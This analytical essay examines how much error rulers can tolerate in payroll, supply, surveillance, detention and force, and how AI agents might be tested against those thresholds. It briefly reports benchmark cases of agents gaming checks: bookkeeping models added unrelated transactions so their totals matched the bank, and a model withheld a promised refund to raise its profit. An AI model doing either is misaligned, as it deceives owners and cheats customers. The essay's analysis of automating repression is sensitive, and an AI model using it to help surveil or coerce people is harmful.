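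Kremer's model assumes that adding more workers can't make up for a bad one. Real supply systems tolerate more error. If a check at each of the twenty steps catches and repairs nine errors in ten, each step's reliability rises from 95 to 99.5 percent, and the whole chain's from 36 to 90 percent. The check has to fail in different cases from the step it checks. Trying each step a second time would raise the chain's reliability to 95 percent if the two attempts were independent, but only to 60 percent if half of the errors happened again. Two copies of the same model may well make the same errors.

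Stocks also help, because a garrison with four weeks of food goes hungry only after four weekly deliveries in a row fail. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in a thousand with the 82 percent chain and about one in six with the 36 percent chain. But if an undiscovered software fault causes the first failure, the next delivery fails for the same reason, and the stock only delays the shortage.

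### Pay and supply before the fall of Kabul

Afghanistan shows how badly these systems can work while the government stays in power, and what can happen when outside help ends. The United States spent nearly $90 billion on the Afghan army and police, which collapsed within weeks in the summer of 2021. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) investigated the causes of the collapse.

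SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) describes units that complained that they had too little ammunition, food and water to keep fighting. The weapons and supplies existed, but the army could not move them quickly enough by road and relied on a small air force, which in turn relied on foreign contractors. In May 2021 the United States began withdrawing the contractors who worked in the country. An Afghan general told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawk helicopters were grounded within months (quoted by the Afghan Studies Center). Soldiers at isolated bases ran out of ammunition, and some died because nobody could fly them to a hospital. WLRN (2022) reports that Afghan leaders recognised only four months before the collapse that their forces had no logistics capability.

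A check meant to prevent theft had made supply delays worse. After a $200 million fuel theft scandal, President Ashraf Ghani moved large contracts to a new central authority in 2015. Food and fuel contracts then often ran months late, sometimes a year or more. The defence ministry planned 108 contracts for 2018 and 2019 but got 49. Commanders were allowed to buy some goods locally, but a former official said the amounts were too small to make much difference.

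Errors in pay were just as serious. SIGAR's *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) examined a $64.8 million system meant to calculate wages automatically. The auditors found 7,100 duplicate and 1,009 invalid identity numbers in 175,195 records. The records listed two soldiers as born in 1900 and one as joining the army in 2050. From January to September 2020, almost $55 million in wages did not reach people registered in the system. The auditors questioned $232 million in payments altogether.

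Much of this was fraud. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Afghan Army*, a former officer recalls that within days of his first posting, a superior asked him to mark absent soldiers as present. Other people collected the wages of these "ghost soldiers". Task & Purpose reports that a new system had removed 42,000 of them from the rolls by 2019. Software can spot an impossible enlistment date, such as 2050, but it has much more trouble spotting a plausible name that a colonel has invented. The false payroll records also led defence planners to count on soldiers who didn't exist.

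Ghani's emphasis on loyalty made the supply problems harder to see. He often replaced commanders and appointed loyalists, and several former officials told SIGAR that nobody dared bring him bad news. The last police chief of Wardak province said the interior ministry's plans were impossible to carry out, "so we had to lie to them." An AI planner in Kabul would have received the same false reports.

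SIGAR blames the collapse first on the American decision to withdraw, followed by the loss of air strikes, poor leadership and the Taliban's skill in exploiting weaknesses, and not mainly on clerks. Its final report (SIGAR 2026) also stresses the early choice of corrupt and abusive allies, which strengthened the insurgency. Nobody can say how long the army would have held out if it had been well fed and regularly paid, but it had survived years of bad administration while American aircraft and contractors made up for it. An evaluator who sees a state running tolerably well on unreliable systems should find out who is correcting the errors and whether they could leave.

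### Wrongful call-ups in Russia

On September 21, 2022, Vladimir Putin ordered a "partial mobilisation" of 300,000 reservists for the war in Ukraine. Recruitment offices worked from outdated records and under pressure to fill quotas. They called up men who were too old, seriously ill or without military experience. The governor of the Khabarovsk region said officials had sent home about half of several thousand men because they did not meet the criteria, and the region's military commissar lost his post.

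Eight days after the mobilisation order, Putin told his Security Council that mistakes had to be corrected. In January 2023 the prosecutor general, Igor Krasnov, reported that more than 9,000 illegally mobilised people had returned home. That would be about 3 percent of the 300,000, but it leaves out people whose complaints failed or who had already died.

The mobilisation did hurt the government. Protests broke out in many cities, hundreds of thousands of people left the country, and Putin's approval in Levada Center polls fell from 83 to 77 percent in a month. Most of this would have happened with perfect records, because people who met every criterion didn't want to go either. The mistakes gave people a safer complaint, because they could attack the call-up of a diabetic father of four without attacking the war, as pro-government commentators did. Officials could then send the man home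 and blame the local office.

Russia has since built an electronic register for call-ups. It should produce fewer summonses for the dead and the elderly, but an error in its rules could affect every region at once, and no local commissar could be blamed for it.

### Phoenix and soldiers' pay

In February 2016 Canada began paying its federal employees through a new system called Phoenix, which was supposed to save about $70 million a year. It underpaid some people, overpaid others and paid some nothing, and repairing the damage has cost billions. By June 2017 the uncorrected errors came to more than half a billion Canadian dollars, and about 150,000 employees, roughly half of those Phoenix paid, were waiting for their cases to be handled.

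Some employees lost their savings or their homes, but the state kept functioning. Employees kept coming to work because they believed they would eventually be paid. They could complain to managers, unions and newspapers without fear, departments issued emergency advances, and the government later paid compensation. Soldiers' pay ran on a separate system. A ruler could not rely on staff to keep working through similar pay problems if nobody trusted his promises and staff were afraid to complain.

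Soldiers who are paid late can respond more dangerously than clerks can. Spain's army in the Netherlands mutinied more than forty times between 1572 and 1607, mostly over arrears, and unpaid troops sacked Antwerp in 1576. But armies have also put up with late pay for years. In 2016, Michael Hechter, Steven Pfaff and Patrick Underwood studied this difference by comparing Royal Navy voyages between 1740 and 1820 that ended in mutiny with similar voyages that did not. They distinguish hardships that sailors expected as part of the job from unexpected ones, such as an outbreak of disease or an unusually cruel captain. Mutiny was most likely when both kinds occurred together. If that holds for modern armies, a payroll that has always run late may be less dangerous than a reliable one that suddenly stops.

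Mutineers often want to bargain. Maggie Dwyer, who studied mutinies in West and Central Africa, describes mutiny as a way for ordinary soldiers to open a dialogue with leaders when their own officers ignore them. In January 2017 soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire mutinied over unpaid bonuses, and the government promised 8,400 of them 12 million CFA francs each (about $20,000). It paid part of this and then tried to cancel the rest, so the soldiers mutinied again in May, and the government paid. The error was expensive, but President Alassane Ouattara stayed in office because the state had the money and the soldiers wanted nothing else.

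The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a payroll system fails to pay 1 percent of an army of 100,000 each month. If the unpaid soldiers are scattered across the army, each of the thousand has a private problem and can borrow from friends. If they all belong to one garrison, a thousand armed people who live together have the same grievance on the same day.

### Which administrative mistakes a ruler can afford

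Many clerical tasks can therefore tolerate errors, because the person harmed notices the mistake, reports it and accepts a correction. Someone whose salary is short, for example, will notice without an auditor's help. Complaints let the state find errors with little effort, but only where people feel safe complaining, so a ruler whom people fear will learn of fewer mistakes.

Complaints also have to reach someone who cares enough to fix the error. If software wrongly stops a widow's pension, the treasury saves money, and the widow may lack the time or legal help to win it back. Such errors can last for years even in democracies. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, pursued welfare recipients for unlawful debts from 2015 to 2019. A ruler who does not depend on elections may never face consequences for such errors.

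| Task | Who notices a mistake | Whether the state can undo it | Error the ruler can bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits for the poor | The claimant, whom officials can ignore | Usually, if anyone tries | A great deal |
| Wages of scattered civil servants | The employee, within a month | Yes, with back pay | A lot, for a while |
| Calling up reservists | The recruit and the family | Yes, until the recruit reaches the front | A moderate amount |
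| Pay for a whole garrison | Everyone in it, at once | Yes, but perhaps too late | Very little |
| Fuel and ammunition in combat | The unit, while fighting | No | Very little once stocks run out |
| Removing senior officers | Their colleagues | Only if they are alive and willing to return | Very little |

Most of a state's paperwork falls in the top rows, so a ruler could hand much of it to unreliable software and stay in power. There are far fewer decisions in the bottom rows, but they can determine whether the ruler keeps the army.

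### AI agents in long operational tasks

Researchers have begun testing whether AI agents can run a business or keep accounts over many steps, which is closer to payroll and supply work than answering single questions. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models a simple task along with the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models could fail only in carrying it out. Many became less accurate over successive steps, partly because seeing their own mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. For these models, the multiplication table above is too optimistic, since it assumes that one failure does not cause another. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

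Checks can let an unreliable model complete much longer tasks. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small model solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, threw out answers that showed signs of confusion, and took votes until one answer was clearly ahead. The system finished without error. Unlike most decisions about a fuel contract, each move in the puzzle has one right answer that does not depend on anyone's honesty.

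Bookkeeping is closer to real administration. In July 2025 the accounting company Penrose published a test in which agents closed a real company's books month by month. The best models stayed close to an accountant's figures at first, but were off by more than 15 percent by the end of the year because early mistakes carried forward. When their totals didn't match the bank's, some models added unrelated transactions to pass the check, much as Afghan commanders had falsified their rolls.

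Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money because Claude sold goods below cost and gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. A second version did much better, partly because of newer models and partly because the company made it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. But when reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar shop that December, they talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation. Officers who claim pay and supplies for soldiers who don't exist could exploit an AI quartermaster that can be persuaded in the same way.

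By February 2026 the problem had partly changed. Andon Labs, which had helped run the shop, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made a record profit in its simulation of a year running a vending machine business. The model had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise the final balance. It also promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it on the grounds that every dollar counted. The model was competent at the business but cheated a customer with little power to enforce the claim, and an owner could not have detected this from the bank balance.

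Newer models have overtaken all the ones tested, so the tests are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often they happen now. Agents already seem good enough for the tasks in the top rows of the table, where people notice mistakes or the ruler doesn't mind them. To judge whether agents can do the tasks in the bottom rows, an evaluator would need to watch one deal with false reports, dishonest staff and broken roads for months, and none of these tests came close to that.

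## Ranking the functions and testing AI against them

The jobs within other functions vary as much as those within the state's paperwork, so the table below ranks jobs separately, starting with those where a ruler can accept the most mistakes. The last column gives the share of a system's actions that can be wrong before the ruler would do better without it. For armed force, these actions include decisions not to fire, because most decisions about whether to fire should end without a shot.

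| Job | Dearer error for the ruler | Who pays | Who notices | Can the ruler undo it? | If every copy fails together | Error the ruler can bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine propaganda posts | A post that backfires | Almost nobody | A few readers | Yes | Readers discover the whole network | Most posts |
| Choosing whom to watch | Missing a plotter | The person watched, investigators | Usually nobody | Yes | One kind of plotter goes unseen | 9 in 10 flags or more |
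| Deleting single posts | Missing a call to gather | The author | Sometimes the author | Yes | A new slogan spreads unchecked | About 9 in 10 deletions |
| Benefits and scattered wages | Not paying someone | The claimant | The claimant | Yes, with back pay | Everyone has the same complaint | About 1 payment in 10, for a while |
| Detaining people outside the ruler's coalition | Depends on the ruler | The detainee and family | The family, within a day | Partly | A district or minority turns hostile | From under 1 in 10 to 9 in 10 detentions (very uncertain) |
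| Blocking a whole service | Blocking something people need | Users and businesses | Millions, at once | Yes, within days | One block already affects everyone | About 1 block in 10 (uncertain) |
| Food, fuel and pay for troops | Not delivering | Soldiers, then the ruler | The unit, at once | While stocks last | The army stops | About 1 delivery in 20, far fewer in combat |
| Official announcements | A false statement that people act on | The ruler | Everyone, at once | Not once crowds have moved | One text already reaches everyone | Under 1 in 10,000 |
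| Removing senior officers | Both are very dear | The officer, then the ruler | Colleagues with troops | Rarely | The army loses one kind of expert | Very few, unless the ruler fears a large plot (uncertain) |
| Armed force against crowds | A wrongful killing, or losing the position | The victims, then the ruler | Everyone, on film | No | A massacre, or an open palace | Under 1 in 10,000 decisions |

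The bands are judgements based on the cases and worked examples for each function, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten.

A job ranks low when people who can hurt the ruler see the mistake before anyone can undo it. The harm to the victim has little effect on the ranking. Years in a Salvadoran prison harm a person far more than a week without Instagram, but a blocked app annoys millions of people at once, while each wrongful arrest angers one family that may have no way to reach the other families.

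Propaganda appears near both ends of the ranking, once for posts and once for decrees, although the same model could write both. An evaluator who gave propaganda a single rating would be badly wrong about one of them. Surveillance and detention also need separate rows, even where one platform does both, as in Xinjiang, because a flag ranks three places lower once an official uses it to arrest people.

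Detention is the hardest job to place. If a government accepts ten innocent detainees for every spy, as Ezhov did, detention belongs beside the watch list. But a government that has to keep the goodwill of the people it confines, as China's did during the lockdowns, may not be able to tolerate an error rate of one in ten. The order of the last three rows is also doubtful. A ruler who means to kill thousands can tolerate many more wrongful killings than the table allows, but not more machines that stall or shoot the police. A crisis can move any row. Deleting posts belongs near the top in a quiet week, but much lower on an evening when everybody could learn where to gather from one missed post.

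### Testing an AI against a band

An evaluator has to test each job separately and judge the results at that job's base rate. In the million-person example, where one person in 1,000 was a threat, fewer than 4 percent of the flags were right. If half the people in a test were threats, 98 percent of the same system's flags would be right. Testing on a sample that matches the real population is wasteful, because 10,000 residents would include only ten threats. The evaluator can more easily measure the two error rates separately, using as many cases of each kind as possible, and then calculate what share of flags would be right at the region's base rate.

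The evaluator also has to fix the decision threshold before the test. The system in the calibration dilemma caught 99 of 100 threats at its low threshold, and 44 percent of its flags were right at its high threshold. A seller could truthfully quote both figures, although no single threshold achieves both. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the first run and reporting each measure separately so that a good score on one cannot hide a bad score on another.

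Each case then needs several runs, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. It also needs several versions that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. If the system flags a resident when the bank records come first but not when the phone records do, the result depends partly on the order of the file. Refusals should be counted separately. GPT-6 Astra's refusal to identify protesters was evidence about its safeguards, not about how well it could have done the job, and a ruler may have a model without those safeguards.

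The evaluator looks for shared failures by giving the same cases to many copies of one model and to models from different developers, then counting the cases that all of them get wrong. If two models each fail on 10 percent of cases independently, both should fail on 1 percent. If the figure is much higher, the ruler gains little by buying the second model as a backup.

Results differ on how much models from different developers have in common. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with people's in psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. It concludes that swapping one family of models for another is unlikely to close the gap with people. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The puzzles that different models solved overlapped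 only weakly, but no model solved more than nine, so together they solved at most 54, and all six failed at least 31. For a ruler who wants a backup, the overlap in failures matters more than the overlap in successes. The three people who took the same test averaged 96 percent.

The last comparison is with the people who do the job now. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the staff of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard expected of an employee. That standard is demanding. The Afghan defence ministry signed 49 of the 108 contracts it had planned, so a model that managed 60 would have been an improvement, even if it did much worse than a good analyst. People's results also vary. When *CogGym* repeated experiments with new participants, their answers explained 84 percent of the variation in the original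 ones, while Gemini's explained 62 percent. Comparing Gemini with a perfect score of 100 percent would therefore overstate how far behind people it was.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still believable, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

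(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 0.0016% | about 187,500 |

The last row is the rate that armed machines had to reach in the million-person example before it was worthwhile for the ruler to have them shoot the people they flagged. If an expert needed ten minutes to prepare and check each trial, 187,500 trials would take about 17 years of full-time work. A single failure makes the test longer, since ruling out a 1 percent failure rate then takes about 470 trials instead of 300.

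Other industries demand even lower rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that an aircraft meets this target through trials alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of flying. Engineers instead study how each part can fail, and nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could go wrong. Nobody can yet analyze a large language model in that way, so evaluators depend much more on trials.

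The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 scenarios ten times each produces 300 results, but if the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, only 30 of them count, and seeing no failures rules out a failure rate of 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Faults that stop every copy at once are even harder to rule out. In the example of the palace guards, all 1,000 machines failed together on one day in 10,000. Confirming that such days are no more common than that would take 30,000 days without such a failure, or 82 years. Using more machines would not shorten the test because they would all fail on the same days.

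The 3/n rule applies only to the conditions of the test, so it does not cover protesters who have worked out what the machines react to.

Showing that a system falls short is much easier than showing that it passes. If the true failure rate were 0.0016 percent, the chance of seeing even one failure in 1,000 trials would be under 2 percent, so one or two failures are strong evidence that the system falls short. Small tests are also enough for the bands that allow many errors. If only 10 percent of a system's flags were real threats, the chance of finding 20 or more in a sample of 100 would be about one in 500, so a result of 20 is strong evidence that the true precision is higher. An evaluator can therefore show with a small test that AI is ready for the top of the table or unready for the bottom. Evaluators can hardly ever prove that it is ready for the bottom, though a desperate or badly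 advised ruler may use it there anyway.

### How reliable AI was in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models get easy things right every time. The exam has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one question and three close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4 percent (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). For the weakest model, the gap between getting a family right at least once and getting it right consistently was 80 points.

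Each of the original questions had been answered incorrectly by at least one of five earlier models, so models probably fail less often at ordinary easy tasks than they do on the exam. But most of a state's work is harder than those easy tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues studied AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. They gave 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 two sets of tasks: 165 that required browsing the web and handling files, and 26 in which an agent served airline customers and could issue refunds. Each agent tried each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, renamed fields, and deliberately made tools fail 20 percent of the time.

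The consistency score for a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four out of five runs scores only 0.36. This is useful to an evaluator because a ruler can give a clerk the tasks that the software always fails, but cannot plan around software that fails at random.

Over the two years, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the web tasks. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. The models' confidence estimates came closer to their overall accuracy, but on the web tasks the estimates got no better at distinguishing wrong answers from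 right ones. An official would need estimates that do this to know which files to check. Newer models have since replaced all 15, and the study did not test deliberate attacks, which people under surveillance would make.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, specializes in longer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of software tasks by how long human experts take to do them. A model tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best 80 percent horizon at about that time was 1 hour and 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. Models have improved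 since, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using.

A ruler who needs 99 percent would learn little from either figure. METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon is 70 minutes, the formula puts the 99 percent horizon at about 19 seconds and the 99.9 percent horizon at less than half a second. Nobody should take those numbers literally. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The curve is also a poor guide to short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly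 changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily beyond that.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3.

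In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes open-ended tasks, and models were weaker where the work took judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Deciding whether a general is loyal also takes judgement, and nobody can score the answer.

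Agents do even worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how they perform inside the company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they finished 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help and failed at three-quarters of the complex coding needed to run finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that an extrapolation from benchmarks would give the best models an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's own work, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but a great many would have to be impossible to explain a gap this large.

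Even a perfect score on the largest of these tests could not rule out a 1 percent failure rate, which is a hundred times the limit in the strictest rows of the ranking.

| Test | Separate cases | Failure rate a perfect score would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 26 | 11% |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | 136 families | 2.2% |
| Web and file tasks | 165 | 1.8% |
| METR's software tasks | 228 | 1.3% |

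Today's models are consistent enough for propaganda posts, watch lists and deletions. Rare threats and people who hide limit them in this work, as the 80 failed attempts to name a culprit in the simulated city suggest. Wages and benefits are a borderline case, and the customer service tasks are the closest test of them. Wrong charges and refunds were the agents' most common violation in those tasks, even though the newest models broke the rules far less often than older ones.

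These tests could not show how well AI would handle the announcements or the shooting. The little evidence about force is unfavourable, since 73 percent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* involved pictures, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. But an armed machine would probably use specialised vision software instead of a chatbot, and the exam did not test such software.

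### Mistakes an evaluator is likely to make

Relying on average accuracy is the easiest mistake to spot, because a single number covers a system that can make two kinds of error and harm several groups of people. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and catastrophically the other 1 percent would look excellent in an average. If a report on a screening system doesn't give separate figures for false alarms and misses, or for officers and everyone else, it probably gives only an average.

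Ignoring base rates is harder to spot, since every figure in the report may be correct. The usual sign is a precision figure given without the number of real threats among the people in the test. The evaluator can ask for that number and recalculate the precision.

An evaluator who studies only regimes that fell will find mistakes everywhere and conclude that mistakes bring rulers down. Suppose 40 rulers have troops fire on a crowd and 10 of them fall, while 60 hold fire and 15 fall. A quarter fall either way, so the shooting made no difference. Yet someone who read only about the 10 would find a shooting shortly before every collapse, and witnesses who blamed it. Evaluators should therefore be wary of any set of cases that all end the same way. A study that includes Bangladesh and Nepal, where governments fell, should also include Iran, where the regime survived. For the same reason, any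 study of wrongful arrests should include Turkey and El Salvador. Studying only regimes that survived is just as misleading, because it makes mistakes look harmless.

The number of people a regime harms is poor evidence of how much error it tolerates, because the harm may be deliberate. Iran's massacre, for example, was mostly deliberate, so the number of deaths is no evidence that the regime would accept unreliable weapons. The errors a ruler tries to correct are better evidence. The Politburo complained when officials arrested the wrong peasants in 1930, and Putin told his officials to send home men who should not have been called up. Both cared about some errors even though they were doing enormous harm on purpose.

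### Whether automating the tolerant functions first matters

Automating the functions at the top of the table years before those at the bottom may not change who holds power. Rulers can use software to monitor citizens, delete content and write text, but they still need people to stop a crowd that reaches the palace. East Germany had about 90,000 full-time secret police in 1989 and far more informers. On October 9 that year, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, the security forces did not shoot, and the regime collapsed within weeks. It already knew a great deal about its opponents, and better surveillance might not have saved it.

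The reply is that watching and detaining people reduces how often the ruler needs to use force. Sania and colleagues draw on research that describes surveillance and intimidation as complements to coercion, because people who expect punishment may never organise. They also cite findings that AI sharply reduces the labour needed for surveillance. A ruler who imprisons opponents before they can call a march needs to give soldiers fewer orders that they might refuse.

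How much surveillance helps a ruler depends on how many crises it prevents. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that soldiers refuse each time a ruler sends them against a crowd. Over four such orders, the chance of at least one refusal is 59 percent. In China, a sizeable increase in police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter. If that meant three orders instead of four, the chance of a refusal would fall to 49 percent, which helps the ruler but still leaves a high risk. Surveillance would have to prevent three of the four crises to lower the chance to 20 percent. The remaining crises may also be the largest, since frightened people hide their discontent until many of them show it at once.

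Nobody seems to have measured directly whether surveillance leads rulers to use less force, and surveillance can increase other kinds of repression. The political scientist Xu Xu found in 2021 that Chinese counties arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Xu argues that rulers had less need to buy off the whole population once they could identify the people most likely to rebel. Early automation mattered a great deal to the activists, whether or not it improved the government's chances of survival.

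The objection also assumes that a ruler can do nothing about soldiers who might refuse orders. Choosing whom to watch is near the top of the table, and a ruler can watch officers as well as students. Wrongly flagging many harmless captains does the ruler little harm as long as the ruler only reads their messages and they don't find out. Bangladesh's generals met on the night of August 4, 2024 and decided that their troops would not fire. Officers who suspect that software reads everything they write and tracks their phones to every meeting would find it much harder to learn whether their colleagues also meant to refuse.
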